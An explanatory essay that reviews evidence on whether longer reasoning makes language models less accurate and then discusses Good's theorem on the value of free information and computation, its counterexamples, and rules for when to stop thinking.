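Wrong answers from reasoning models are usually longer than right ones. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026), models were right over 80% of the time when they wrote fewer than 256 tokens and less than 30% of the time when they wrote more than 1,024. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorts DeepSeek-R1's answers to MATH-500, a set of competition problems, into ten groups by length. Accuracy peaked at 93.3% in the third and fourth shortest groups and was 44.4% in the longest.

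Lower accuracy in long answers doesn't by itself show that the model should have written less. Models reason longer on hard questions, and a chain of reasoning that has gone wrong tends to run on. Either of these could make long answers less accurate even if extra reasoning never did any harm.

### Hard questions draw long reasoning

Suppose a model answers 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones, and mostly saves its long reasoning for the hard ones.

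| | Short chains | Long chains |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 90 chains, 90% right | 10 chains, 95% right |
| Hard questions | 10 chains, 20% right | 90 chains, 40% right |
| All questions | 100 chains, 83% right | 100 chains, 45.5% right |

Long chains are more accurate than short ones on both easy and hard questions, but 37.5 percentage points less accurate overall, because most of them are attempts at hard questions. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. If half the chains of each length had been attempts at easy questions, 55% of the short chains and 67.5% of the long ones would have been correct.

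So a correlation across different questions is almost no evidence of what extra reasoning does. The correlation also varies between models. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* found that Qwen3-30B-Thinking was still right 84.4% of the time in the group with its longest answers, only a few points below its best. That model writes at length on nearly everything, so a long answer from it doesn't suggest an error.

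### A chain that has gone wrong runs on

Researchers can control for difficulty by comparing several answers to the same question, but this doesn't show whether length causes mistakes or results from them.

Suppose a model solves a problem in 1,000 tokens 70% of the time and then stops. The other 30% of the time, it detects an error, writes another 3,000 tokens, and fixes the error in 30% of those cases. Its short answers are always right, and its long ones are right only 30% of the time. Yet the extra tokens never cause an error, and stopping every chain at 1,000 tokens would lower accuracy from 79% to 70%.

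Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) made this kind of comparison in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* with ten reasoning models, drawing 16 answers to each of 498 questions. For most models, the shorter answers to a question were more accurate, especially on harder mathematics. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) reports that the relationship between length and accuracy is strongest on questions a model sometimes gets right. Accuracy on those questions peaked at or slightly below the average length of the correct answers, and much shorter answers also did badly.

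There is direct evidence that the mistake often comes before the extra length. In *Re²*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) drew 128 answers per problem from two small models and found that the long ones typically contained a serious early mistake, such as a wrong method. They then cut wrong answers short and let the model continue from the part they kept. For most of these answers, the chance of success had already dropped significantly when they kept only the first 20%, so the remaining 80% can't have caused that drop. Some of these drops may be due to chance, since the study counted any that passed a threshold.

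The natural-length results in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* also compare answers to the same question, but they don't show whether longer reasoning causes errors or errors cause longer reasoning. This matters most for the logic puzzles, where the decline in accuracy with length disappeared when models were given set budgets. Gema and colleagues suggest that models are worse at choosing their own reasoning length than at following a budget. The difference is explained at least as well if errors cause longer reasoning. The longest answers were full of second-guessing and attempts to resolve contradictions, as one would expect from a model that had already made a mistake.

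### Extra words and failed attempts

In *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, Wang and Reid (2026) sampled 25 models repeatedly and paired short answers with answers at least 1.5 times as long that a language model judged to follow the same plan. In the raw data, one Qwen3-4B model had a correlation of −0.25 between length and accuracy. With the plan held fixed, the relationship almost vanished. On MATH-500, the longer answers were 0.5 percentage points less accurate for 13 reasoning models and 1.9 points more accurate for five models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output.

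This is good evidence that wordiness is harmless, but weaker evidence that further reasoning is. Extra reasoning might cause errors by leading a model to abandon a good plan, and the pairing excludes those cases.

Feng and colleagues used a language model to mark the steps that belonged to abandoned attempts. The share of these steps predicted wrong answers better than length did. Choosing the one of 64 answers with the smallest share raised accuracy on AIME 2025 by roughly 5 to 13 points over a random choice. Feng and colleagues call this causal evidence, but the rule would work just as well if abandoned attempts were only a sign of difficulty. For the same reason, choosing the shortest of several answers can be sensible even if length doesn't cause errors.

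Their second experiment is more convincing. They cut chains that had ended in a wrong answer just after an abandoned attempt, then let the model continue with that attempt either left in or deleted. Deleting the last abandoned attempt raised the success rate from 9.7% to 23.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 16.5% to 27.3% for GPT-OSS-120B. So a failed attempt can still affect a model's output after the model has abandoned it. The effect is probably smaller in a typical chain, since the researchers edited only chains that had gone wrong. Replacing the failed attempt with a short summary worked nearly as well as deleting it, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the amount of text from that of its content.

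### Telling a model how long to reason

An experimenter can avoid both problems by choosing the reasoning length. The model then answers each question at every length, and a mistake in the chain can't affect the length instruction, which came before it. But the instruction may change more than the length, or may barely change the length.

Both concerns apply to the set budgets that Gema and colleagues used. Their prompts combined a token budget with phrases such as "think harder" and "ultrathink", and the requested budget correlated only modestly with how much the models wrote. A flat result is therefore weak evidence that length is harmless. A drop shows that the prompt did harm, but it may have done so by making an easy question seem difficult. Claude Opus 4's decline on the counting questions also appeared without set budgets.

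Bogdan (2026), in *Free Energy Heuristics*, ran a smaller experiment but fixed the main hypothesis in advance. Seven models answered each of 45 questions five times under each of five instructions, giving 7,875 responses. On 31 of the questions, such as forecasts with nothing to base them on, a response counted as right if the model recognised that the question had no determinable answer. The other 14 were controls with definite answers.

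| Instruction | Accuracy on questions with no determinable answer |
|---|---|
| Answer directly | 77.1% |
| Reason in three steps or fewer | 66.5% |
| Reason in about seven steps | 64.7% |
| Reason in about 15 steps | 64.4% |
| Reason with no set length | 62.1% |

On the controls, reasoning lowered accuracy by only 1.7 points on average.

In the same data, the result reversed when Bogdan analysed the number of steps the models wrote instead of the length they were told to write. More steps then appeared to help on the unanswerable questions relative to the controls. The number of steps is determined during the attempt, so it partly reflects how well the attempt is going. When Bogdan used only the differences in step count that the instructions had produced, the harm reappeared.

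Most of the drop in accuracy comes from reasoning at all rather than from reasoning for longer. Accuracy fell by 10.6 points between a direct answer and three steps, and by only 4.4 points over the rest of the range. A request to work step by step may also imply that there is an answer to find. The effect was clear in three Qwen models, uncertain in GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and reversed in Phi-3.5, one of the weakest models.

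*SLMJury* (2026) found a similar contrast when it limited small models to either 10 or 8,192 tokens to judge whether another model's answer was correct. With the larger limit, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy fell from 96.0% to 85.5% on one set of mathematics answers, because plausible steps in the wrong solutions misled it. On WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, the larger limit raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 71.4% to 94.6%.

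Researchers can also change reasoning length without changing the prompt, by adjusting the numbers a model computes internally as it writes. In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026), small adjustments in either direction changed accuracy by only about one percentage point. Large adjustments produced repetitive loops instead of further reasoning. In *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), adjustments that shortened the reasoning also lowered performance. These results give little reason to think the models would have done better by writing less.

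### Forcing a model to continue

Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, changed length much more forcefully. Whenever a model tried to stop reasoning, they replaced the end-of-reasoning marker with the word "Wait" and made the model continue. The table shows the results for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K.

| Average reasoning length | Accuracy |
|---|---|
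| 385 tokens (the model's usual length) | 82.2% |
| 1,100 tokens | 87.3% |
| 15,980 tokens | 70.3% |

The researchers found the same rise and fall with two larger models and on two other sets of problems. Confounding by difficulty can't explain this pattern, because every question appears at every length. Reverse causation can't explain it either, because the researchers decided when to add "Wait".

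Ghosal and colleagues think that forced reasoning makes a model's answers more varied, which helps at first and then hurts. In their simple model, answers are numbers spread around a typical value at distance d from the right one, and an answer scores more the closer it is to being right. The average score is proportional to

(1/s) exp(−d² / 2s²),

where s² is the variance of the answers plus a constant for how forgiving the scoring is. The score is highest when s equals d. If d is 3 and the constant is 1, answers with a standard deviation of 0.5 score 0.010 on average, because they almost never get near the target. A standard deviation of 2.8 raises the score to 0.081, and one of 10 lowers it to 0.038, because most answers then miss in one direction or the other.

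They tested this by measuring entropy, which is zero if a model always responds the same way and rises as its responses become more varied. On MATH-500, entropy rose from 0.02 to 3.0 as forced reasoning grew from about 2,700 to 16,100 tokens, while accuracy fell from 83.2% to 78.3%. But 3.0 seems far too high for the final answers alone, because with 78.3% of answers right, the model would have to spread the rest over more than a thousand different wrong answers per question. The measure probably also captured differences in wording.

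The model is better read as an analogy, since a close answer on a mathematics test earns no credit. Ghosal and colleagues also call the early gains an illusion, but an increase in accuracy from 82.2% to 87.3% is useful, whatever the reason.

The decline is real, but it shows what happens when someone repeatedly overrules a model's decision to stop, using a word that suggests it has made a mistake. This differs from a model choosing to write 16,000 tokens on a hard problem. The study also covered only models with at most 8 billion parameters, all trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. Using the same 16,000 tokens for separate short chains and taking a majority vote raised the smallest model's GSM8K accuracy by 10.1 points, so the harm came from how the tokens were used.

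### Cutting the chain short

The opposite intervention is to interrupt a chain of reasoning and ask for the answer. That answer can differ from the one the model would give if it had kept its reasoning short from the start. In *Broken Chains* (2026), a Gemini model solved 67% of AIME problems with no reasoning but only 17% with a chain cut short. Because a partial chain can lead to worse results than no chain, interrupting the model can exaggerate the benefit of longer reasoning.

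A fairer comparison starts many continuations from the same point, as Zhou and colleagues did when they found that continuing from a right answer lowered the score by 3.6 points. The text is identical up to that point, so the continuations can't differ in difficulty or earlier mistakes. But because they all start from right answers, the experiment can't measure how often continuing corrects a wrong one.

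### Unfinished answers and faulty questions

Some of the apparent harm from longer reasoning comes from scoring. Most tests limit how many tokens a model may write, and an answer that hits the limit usually counts as wrong. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, varied only this limit while Qwen3-8B answered the 1,319 GSM8K test questions.

| Token limit | Answers cut off | Accuracy |
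|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% | 0.08% |
| 128 | 99.1% | 4.85% |
| 256 | 59.2% | 51.55% |
| 512 | 3.0% | 92.04% |
| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.18% |

In a separate run with extended reasoning on and a limit of 256 tokens, the same model scored 8.4%, compared with 51.55% in the table. The score was low because the reasoning used up all 256 tokens before the model could answer, so the difference isn't evidence that reasoning makes the model worse at arithmetic.

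Larger token limits reduce truncation but don't always eliminate it. According to *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), a limit of 32,768 tokens cut off fewer than 1% of answers on MATH-500. On AIME, it cut off 7% to 11% of answers from reasoning models and 0.3% to 7% from other models. Many of those answers might have been wrong anyway, but all of them are scored as wrong, which affects the longest chains most.

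Measured accuracy also depends on how the scoring program finds the final answer in the text. Verma scored the same set of responses with three rules and got accuracies from 54.6% to 90.4%.

Faulty questions can have a similar effect. Suppose the answer key is wrong for 2% of a test's questions, and models produce very long chains on them. If those chains are all in the longest tenth, they make up a fifth of that group and could lower its accuracy by 20 points.

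Both problems came up in a 2025 dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*. In that paper, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple gave reasoning models puzzles of increasing size, and accuracy fell to about zero beyond a certain size. In a reply called *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen pointed out that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, so no model could have passed them.

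Lawsen also argued that the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs, required more text than the models could write. Moving n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. At ten tokens per move, 15 discs need about 328,000 tokens, far above the limit of 64,000. But ten discs need only about 10,000, and models were already failing at that size. The limit therefore explains the failures on the largest puzzles but not why models began failing on smaller ones.

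The dispute does little to settle whether length does harm, because a larger puzzle is a different and harder problem. The Apple researchers also found that models wrote less once the puzzles became too hard for them.

### The harm that remains

Difficulty and early mistakes probably account for most of the raw gap in accuracy between short and long answers. In the stronger experiments, longer reasoning still does harm under fairly specific conditions. Some questions tend to lead models into a wrong line of thought, such as counting questions with mathematical distractors or forecasts with nothing to base them on. In other cases, researchers made small models continue far past the point where they would have stopped. Failed attempts also seem to make later ones worse, which would make some long chains less accurate than a fresh start.

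None of these experiments shows that a current reasoning model would be more accurate overall if it stopped reasoning earlier than it normally does. To test this directly, researchers could pick random points in the model's reasoning, regardless of whether its answer at that point was right, and compare the accuracy of stopping there with that of several fresh continuations from the same point. They would need a model trained to answer well when interrupted and a token limit high enough for almost every continuation to finish.

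## When free computation cannot lower expected value

Extra computation can make programs and language models choose worse, which seems to conflict with a basic result in decision theory. In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved that a rational agent never expects free information to make its decision worse. If computation works like information, the theorem should also cover thinking, so an agent that thinks for free and still chooses worse must violate one of the theorem's premises.

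### Good's theorem

*I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (Halpern and Pass, 2011) describes an investor who can buy a bond or a stock. The bond is worth 1 in any market. The stock is worth 3 in a good market, which has a probability of 2/3, and −4 in a bad one. On average the stock is worth 2/3, so the investor should buy the bond. An investor who could first learn which market was coming would buy the stock in the good market and the bond in the bad one, for an average of 7/3. The information is therefore worth 4/3.

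In general, suppose an agent can either choose an option now or first learn the answer to a question. Let P(k) be the probability of answer k, and V(a, k) the expected value of option a if the answer is k. The two plans are worth

- deciding now: max over a of Σₖ P(k) V(a, k);
- learning first: Σₖ P(k) × (max over a of V(a, k)).

The second is at least as large because the best option now, a\*, is still available after any answer. The best option given that answer is therefore at least as good as a\*. This holds for every answer, so the average of the maximums is at least the maximum of the averages. The two are equal only if a\* remains a best option after every possible answer.

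In *Don't look now*, Ahmed and Salow (2017) compare the agent to a government that sets tax rules to maximise total after-tax income. If the government can choose the best rules for each state separately, total after-tax income will be at least as high as under any single set of national rules.

Others had the idea before Good. According to Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge*, Frank Ramsey sketched a version in unpublished notes in the 1920s, and Leonard Savage proved one in 1954. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, identifies a 1931 article by Hosiasson as another forerunner.

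The theorem applies to the average over all possible answers, calculated with the agent's own probabilities. It doesn't guarantee a better outcome on any particular occasion, since a good forecast can still mislead.

### What the proof assumes

Good's proof is short because it relies on a standard theory of rational choice and learning. Written out in full, its premises are:

- The agent has an exact probability for everything relevant and chooses the option with the highest expected value.
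- The probabilities of the possible states of the world are the same whichever option the agent considers.
- Learning costs nothing in money, time or missed opportunities.
- Learning changes neither the state of the world nor the options. Skyrms recalls a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure that it is.
- The possible answers exclude one another and cover every case, and the agent learns exactly which one is true.
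- The agent updates by conditioning, so its new probability for anything is its old probability for that thing given the answer.
- The agent then chooses the best option according to its new probabilities.
- The agent is certain beforehand that it will update and choose in this way.
- The agent already knows every logical consequence of what it believes.

The last premise makes the theorem, as it stands, useless for analyzing computation. An agent that knew every logical consequence of the rules of chess would already know the best move in every position, so it would gain nothing by thinking.

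### Treating a computation as an observation

The philosopher Ian Hacking suggested a way round this problem in 1967. Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, develops his idea of a personally possible world, one that a person hasn't yet ruled out by experience or reasoning. Someone who hasn't done the division may think 1,027 could be prime, although it equals 13 × 79. Doing the division rules out that possibility, just as looking out of the window can rule out rain.

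Good's proof works for these possibilities too, so an agent that can reason for free should do any reasoning that might change its decision. Pettigrew uses this to explain why we might expect an ideal reasoner with unlimited computation to know every logical truth but not every fact about the world, since it would still have to use resources to observe those facts.

Halpern and Pass similarly add "impossible" states, such as one in which a composite number is prime. In one of their examples, a person wins $1,000 for correctly saying whether a number is prime, loses $1,000 for a wrong answer and gets $1 for passing. If the person thinks both answers equally likely, guessing has an expected payoff of $0, so passing is better. A free calculation that is right 90% of the time would raise the expected payoff to $800.

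Allowing impossible states weakens a common argument against inconsistent probabilities. People whose probabilities are inconsistent will accept sets of bets that are certain to lose money, and philosophers often use this to show that such people are irrational. But if a person may treat impossibilities as possible, the loss is no longer certain from that person's point of view. *How to apply Rates of Incoherence to Uncertainty about Logic and Mathematics* (2019) therefore raises the question of what is left of the distinction between coherent and incoherent probabilities. Pettigrew responds to a related worry by saying that we can still criticise people for not doing reasoning that was worth the effort.

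There is a further difficulty. Conditioning requires a list of possible answers, and people who sit down to think often can't list what might occur to them. Skyrms shows that the theorem doesn't need such a list. It needs only a condition on how the agent regards its own future opinions, which he calls (M):

P(q, given that my later probability for q will be x) = x.

For decisions, we can state the condition in terms of estimated values. Write Q(a) for the agent's present estimate of option a and Q′(a) for its estimate after the computation. Two things must be true:

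- The present estimate equals the expected value of the later one, so Q(a) = E[Q′(a)].
- The later estimates are calibrated. Among all the cases in which the agent ends up with a particular set of estimates, each option's average true value equals its estimate.

The second requirement means the option the agent chooses after computing will be worth its estimate on average. The value of computing first is therefore E[max Q′(a)]. By the same argument as before, this is at least max E[Q′(a)], which equals max Q(a) by the first requirement. So free computation can't lower expected value.

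The first requirement rules out predictable changes of mind. As Skyrms puts it, "If you know where you're going, you're already there." Ulysses violates (M) because he expects the Sirens' song to convince him that the rocks are safe, even though he knows the rocks will still be just as dangerous, so he is right to have himself tied up. A person who knows that an hour of brooding always ends in unjustified gloom has a similar reason not to brood before a decision.

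Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald built this view of computation into their theory of metareasoning. In Liu's summary (*Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3*, 1999), the result of each computation is evidence, and the estimated value of an action is its expected value given all the evidence so far. With estimates like these, a computation can be a mistake only because of the time or other resources it uses. *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (Russell and Wefald, 1989) describes an Othello program that chose its computations using a similar approach. It soundly beat an alpha-beta search with the same evaluation function while examining significantly fewer positions.

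### A free check on a theorem

Suppose an agent can take a sure payoff of 0.5 or bet on a mathematical conjecture. The bet pays 1 if the conjecture is true and nothing otherwise, and the agent gives the conjecture a probability of 0.1. The agent can also run a free check that is right 80% of the time, whether the conjecture is true or false.

Of 1,000 conjectures like this one, 100 are true. The check passes 80 of the true ones and 180 of the 900 false ones, so a conjecture that passes has a probability of 80/260, or 0.31, of being true. A calibrated agent keeps the sure 0.5 whatever the result, so the check does not change its expected value.

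An agent that assumes the check is always right bets whenever the result is "yes". It wins 80 of 260 bets and takes the sure payoff of 0.5 in the other 740 cases, for an average of (80 + 370)/1,000, or 0.45. That is a tenth less than it would get without the check, even though the computation is free.

The check becomes useful once it is right more than 90% of the time, because a "yes" then raises the probability above 0.5. At 95% accuracy, a calibrated agent averages 0.525.

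The agent that trusts the check violates both requirements. If it believes the conjecture with probability 0.8 after a "yes" and 0.2 after a "no", its probability after the check will average 0.356, although its present probability is 0.1.

Satisfying only the first requirement isn't enough. Suppose the agent's reflections have nothing to do with the conjecture, and the agent ends up assigning the conjecture a probability of 0.6 one time in six and 0 the rest of the time. The average is 0.1, as it should be. But the bets the agent makes after reaching 0.6 win only 10% of the time, so its average payoff falls to 0.43.

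An agent can also wrongly believe that it meets both requirements. If it believes the check is right 95% of the time when the true figure is 80%, it will bet after every "yes". It expects an average payoff of 0.525 but gets 0.45. The theorem still holds, because it is about the payoff the agent expects. It applies to the agent's actual payoffs only if the agent is right about how reliable its computations are.

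### Minimax as a failure of calibration

Minimax treats estimated values as if they were exact at every level of the tree. Even if the evaluation function gives calibrated probabilities, the values minimax computes from them usually aren't calibrated. The product rule was meant to correct this flaw.

In Pearl's board-splitting game, the harm comes from how minimax uses the information it gathers. With 14 moves left, minimax's accuracy falls from 60.1% with a one-move search to 50.1% with a 12-move search, even though the deeper search has all the information the shallow one had. The one-move search counts the 1s on the board that each move leaves. The 12-move search ends at four-square pieces of that board, so adding up the 1s in all the pieces that follow a move gives the same count. A program could therefore search 12 moves deep, choose its move by these totals and still be 60.1% accurate.

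The counts are easy to calibrate here, because only a count of two leaves a four-square position undecided. Max wins with four of the six possible arrangements of two 1s, so such a position should score 2/3. The pieces of the board are independent, so the product rule gives the exact probability that each move wins, given all the counts. By Good's theorem, a calibrated program that chooses the move with the higher probability can't do worse than 60.1%.

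The theorem also does not cover many searches because they discard information. It compares deciding on what one already knows with deciding on that plus something more, but a deeper minimax search usually replaces the nearer evaluations instead of adding to them. If the nearer evaluations contain information that the distant ones lack, losing it can make the decision worse even when the distant ones are calibrated.

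However, decision accuracy can fall while expected value rises. Suppose a safe option pays 1 and a gamble pays 10 with a probability of 5%. The safe option has the higher expected value and is the better choice 95% of the time. Now suppose a free computation shows a quarter of the time that the gamble's chance of paying is 20%, and the rest of the time that it is zero. A calibrated agent takes the gamble when its chance is 20%, which raises the average payoff from 1 to 1.25, but the agent now makes the better choice only 80% of the time. Search pathology, in the sense of a fall in accuracy, could therefore be rational when the stakes are unequal. Unequal stakes can't explain the results in Pearl's game, where every win is worth the same.

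### Agents that misread their evidence

Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls Good's conclusion "clearly false". The proof is valid, so the dispute is about whether rational agents must satisfy its premises.

Ahmed and Salow cite the economist John Geanakoplos, who traced failures of the theorem to flaws in how people process information, such as forgetfulness, wishful thinking and taking a signal at face value. Suppose a used car is equally likely to have a bad engine, bad brakes or no fault. It is worth $10,000 if it has no fault and nothing otherwise, and the price is $4,000. Without more information, the car is worth $3,333 on average, so the buyer should refuse.

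A free inspection report now lists only the parts in good order. If the brakes are bad, the report lists only the engine. A naive buyer rules out a bad engine, thinks the car has an even chance of being sound, and buys it. The same happens if the engine is bad. If the car is sound, the report lists both parts and the buyer is sure that it is sound. The buyer therefore buys every time and loses $667 on average. The buyer can avoid this mistake by conditioning on everything the report reveals, including what it leaves out.

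Ahmed and Salow argue that the theorem can fail even for someone who makes no such mistake. Their example is a clock with one hand, no marks and 60 possible positions. A person who glances at it can tell where the hand is only to within one position. If the hand is at 53, the person learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54.

Before looking, the person can bet that the hand is at an odd position or that it is at an even one. Each bet costs 60 cents and pays $1 if it wins, so neither is worth buying. But if the person looks and the hand is at 53, two of the three positions the person can't rule out are even. The bet on even now seems worth 67 cents, so the person buys it and loses. Looking leads the person to buy the losing bet at every position, so someone who foresees this should refuse to look.

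This case violates the premise that the possible answers exclude one another. When the hand is at 53, the person's evidence doesn't rule out 52, where the evidence would have been different. So the person can't tell exactly what the evidence is. Anyone who could would know the hand was at 53, because only that position produces this evidence, and would win the bet.

One reply is that people can always tell what their evidence is, so the description must be wrong. Ahmed and Salow answer that philosophers dispute this, and that a principle as obvious as "look before you leap" shouldn't depend on it. Another reply is that a glance would leave most of the probability on the middle position. If that position got 80%, the person would buy the winning bet. But with suitable prices, the problem returns whenever each outer position gets more than 25%.

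If people's evidence works this way, the example is an exception to Good's theorem, but not to the calibration condition. Whenever this person gives "odd" a probability of 2/3, the hand is at an even position, so the later estimates are as badly calibrated as they could be.

Ahmed and Salow propose a weaker principle that is consistent with the example. A rational agent will make its action depend on the true answer to a question whenever doing so is free and it can choose the form of dependence that looks best beforehand. This is hard to deny, because the agent can still choose to ignore the answer. A programmer has this choice when deciding in advance how a program's move will depend on its search results. The agent at the clock doesn't, because looking commits it to acting on whatever it then believes.

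### Risk aversion and imprecise probabilities

Some philosophers reject the premise that a rational agent must maximise expected value. Most people prefer a sure $1 million to a lottery with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. These two preferences cannot both maximise expected value, whatever values the prizes are given.

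Ahmed and Salow show how such preferences conflict with Good's theorem. Suppose a draw from 100 tickets settles both choices. Ticket 1 is the unlucky one in the first lottery, tickets 2 to 11 pay $5 million, and the rest make no difference to either choice. Before choosing, the person can learn for free whether the ticket is one of the first 11. If it is, both choices become the same one, between $1 million for certain and a ten-in-eleven chance of $5 million. Whichever option the person then prefers, that preference reverses one of the two original preferences, so the person has a reason to avoid the information before making the corresponding original choice.

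Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility permits preferences of this kind. Its agents can give reduced weight to the chance of doing better than the worst outcome. Suppose an agent squares each such chance, and faces the bet on the conjecture with a check that is right 99% of the time. After a "yes", the conjecture has a probability of 0.917, which squares to 0.84. That is above 0.5, so the agent would bet.

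Before running the check, however, the agent sees a plan with a 99.1% chance of getting at least 0.5 and a 9.9% chance of getting 1. It values the plan at

0.991² × 0.5 + 0.099² × 0.5 = 0.496,

which is less than the sure 0.5. The agent would therefore turn down a free and almost perfect check.

Critics argue that such agents can be exploited because they will pay to avoid information. Defenders respond that nobody is in a position to exploit them in practice. Critics also argue that the agent could run the check and still take 0.5, as it originally planned. That would remove the harm, but the agent would have to act against its preferences at the time.

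Whichever side is right, this is a different kind of harm from search pathology. The 99% check would raise the risk-averse agent's average payoff from 0.5 to 0.545, so it makes the plan worse only by a standard that gives extra weight to bad outcomes.

The theorem can also fail for agents whose probabilities are ranges instead of exact numbers. Suppose you are about to bet on a fair coin that someone has already tossed. The bet costs 40 cents and pays $1 on heads, so your expected profit is 10 cents. You also have no idea whether some unrelated claim is true, so your probability for it ranges from 0 to 1. You can learn for free whether the coin and the claim match, meaning that either the coin landed heads and the claim is true, or the coin landed tails and the claim is false.

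If they match, heads is as probable as the claim, and if they don't, heads is as probable as the claim being false. Either way, your probability for heads widens from 0.5 to the whole range from 0 to 1. A cautious agent that judges each option by its worst expected value will then refuse the bet, so it expects to lose 10 cents by getting the information.

Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, prefer decision rules that permit agents with imprecise probabilities to avoid free evidence over rules that require them to avoid it. For example, a rule that permits any option that is best under some probability in the range would still allow you to take the bet after learning the answer. The trouble comes from how the cautious rule handles the range, because Good's theorem would hold for an agent who used any single probability in it consistently from the start.

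### Predictors and rivals

The remaining exceptions involve someone else who responds to how the agent thinks. In Newcomb's problem, the agent can take only an opaque box, or take that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A good predictor has put $1 million in the opaque box only if she predicted that the agent would take that box alone.

Skyrms adds a free look inside the opaque box to Newcomb's problem, and the agent is told that the predictor is just as accurate about people who look. Under evidential decision theory, where acts are evaluated by how good the news of them would be, the agent should refuse. Anyone who looked would take both boxes whatever they saw, so looking would be evidence that the opaque box was empty. The theorem that free information cannot lower expected value fails here because the probabilities of the states depend on which option the agent chooses. Skyrms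 shows that the theorem does hold under causal decision theory, where acts are evaluated by what they would bring about.

Deliberation can still be a mistake under causal decision theory if it may never end. In another of Skyrms's examples, a demon has put money in whichever of two boxes she predicted you wouldn't choose, and she will punish you if you choose at random. As you lean towards one box, the other looks better, so you change your mind, and the cycle repeats. Skyrms replies that thinking isn't free here, because it might not produce a decision. The theorem has to apply to a whole plan for deliberating, including the chance that it fails to produce a choice.

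Ordinary rivals can make knowledge harmful even if they don't predict anything. Suppose a painting has an even chance of being genuine. A genuine one is worth 80 to its owner and 100 to a buyer, and a fake is worth nothing to either. If neither knows whether it is genuine, it is worth 40 to the owner and 50 to the buyer on average, so they can agree on a price of 45.

Suppose the owner can find out whether the painting is genuine by working through old family papers, and the buyer knows she has done so. She would sell a genuine painting only for 80 or more, which is too much for a buyer who can't tell it from a fake. At any lower price, the buyer would expect to get a fake. So there is no sale, and the owner keeps a painting worth 40 on average instead of getting 45 in cash.

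The owner loses because the buyer knows she has studied the papers, not because she uses her own knowledge badly. If she could study them secretly, she would keep a genuine painting and sell a fake for 45, for an average of 62.5. In the theorem's terms, studying the papers openly changes her options because it removes the offer of 45.

Nau measured search pathology by comparing each chosen move with the correct one under perfect play, so the pathology doesn't depend on an opponent noticing how far the program has searched.

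## Deciding when to stop thinking

If thinking takes no time or money, a calibrated agent has no reason to stop early, because it never expects more thinking to make its decision worse. Otherwise, it needs a rule for when to stop and act.

If Q(a) and Q′(a) are again the agent's estimates of option a before and after a computation, the value of the computation is

E[max Q′(a)] − max Q(a) − cost.

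The difference between the first two terms is how much the agent expects its choice to improve. It is zero if no possible result would change the choice, as with the 80% reliable check on a conjecture. The 95% reliable check raised the average payoff by 0.025, so it is worth running if its cost is below that.

The formula also applies to a plan of computations, which specifies what to compute first and then, depending on the result, whether to stop or what to compute next. The plan's cost is the average total cost of the computations it leads to. The ideal rule is to keep thinking while some plan has positive value, and otherwise to act on the best current estimate.

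### Weighing improvement against delay

The idea is almost as old as Good's theorem. According to *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014), Matheson used a theory of the value of information in 1968 to show that choosing what to compute is itself a decision problem. Good independently proposed controlling a chess program's search this way in the same year.

Eric Horvitz developed the idea in the 1980s for decisions such as choosing a treatment while the patient's condition gets worse. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, analyse a program whose answer is worth 1 − e^(−kt) after t seconds, so that each second improves it less than the one before. If each second of delay costs c, the program should stop when the next moment's improvement only just covers its cost, which happens at

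t* = ln(k/c) / k.

With k = 0.1 and c = 0.04, the best time to stop is after 9.16 seconds, when the answer is worth 0.23 after subtracting the penalty for delay. Doubling c shortens the best time to 2.23 seconds and reduces the net value to 0.02. With the original c, running the program for 20 seconds would produce a better answer than stopping at 9.16, but the net value would be only about 0.06.

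This calculation assumes that the program improves at a known, steady rate. Russell and Wefald's theory also covers uncertain results. According to *Learning to select computations* (2017), they defined the value of a computation as the expected improvement from doing it and then continuing in the best way, minus a penalty for all the computation used. Applying this ideal rule exactly would mean considering every computation that might follow, so in their Othello program they valued each search step as if it were the last. The program played well, although they showed that this assumption does not hold in general.

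### Why looking one computation ahead stops too early

Suppose an agent can take a sure payoff of 0.5 or make a bet that pays 1 if two lemmas both hold. Each lemma holds with probability 0.4, independently of the other, so the bet has an expected payoff of 0.16. Checking a lemma shows for certain whether it holds and subtracts 0.02 from the agent's payoff.

Checking one lemma can't change the agent's choice. If the lemma fails, the bet is worthless, and if it holds, the bet is worth 0.4, which is still less than 0.5. An agent that looks only one computation ahead will conclude that checking would lower its payoff by 0.02 and gain nothing, so it will take the 0.5.

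A better plan is to check one lemma and, if it holds, check the other. We can find the plan's value by working backwards:

1. If the first lemma holds, a second check leads to a payoff of 1 with probability 0.4 and 0.5 otherwise. That averages 0.7, or 0.68 after paying for the check.
2. If the first lemma fails, the agent takes the 0.5.
3. The first check is therefore worth 0.4 × 0.68 + 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.02, or 0.552.

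The plan raises the expected payoff to 0.58, before subtracting 0.028 for the 1.4 checks it needs on average. The agent that looks one step ahead therefore gives up 0.052.

An agent with calibrated estimates that looks only one step ahead can think too little but never too much. It continues only when one more computation is worth doing, and in that case doing the computation and then stopping is better than stopping now. Looking only one step ahead is therefore a poor explanation for overthinking.

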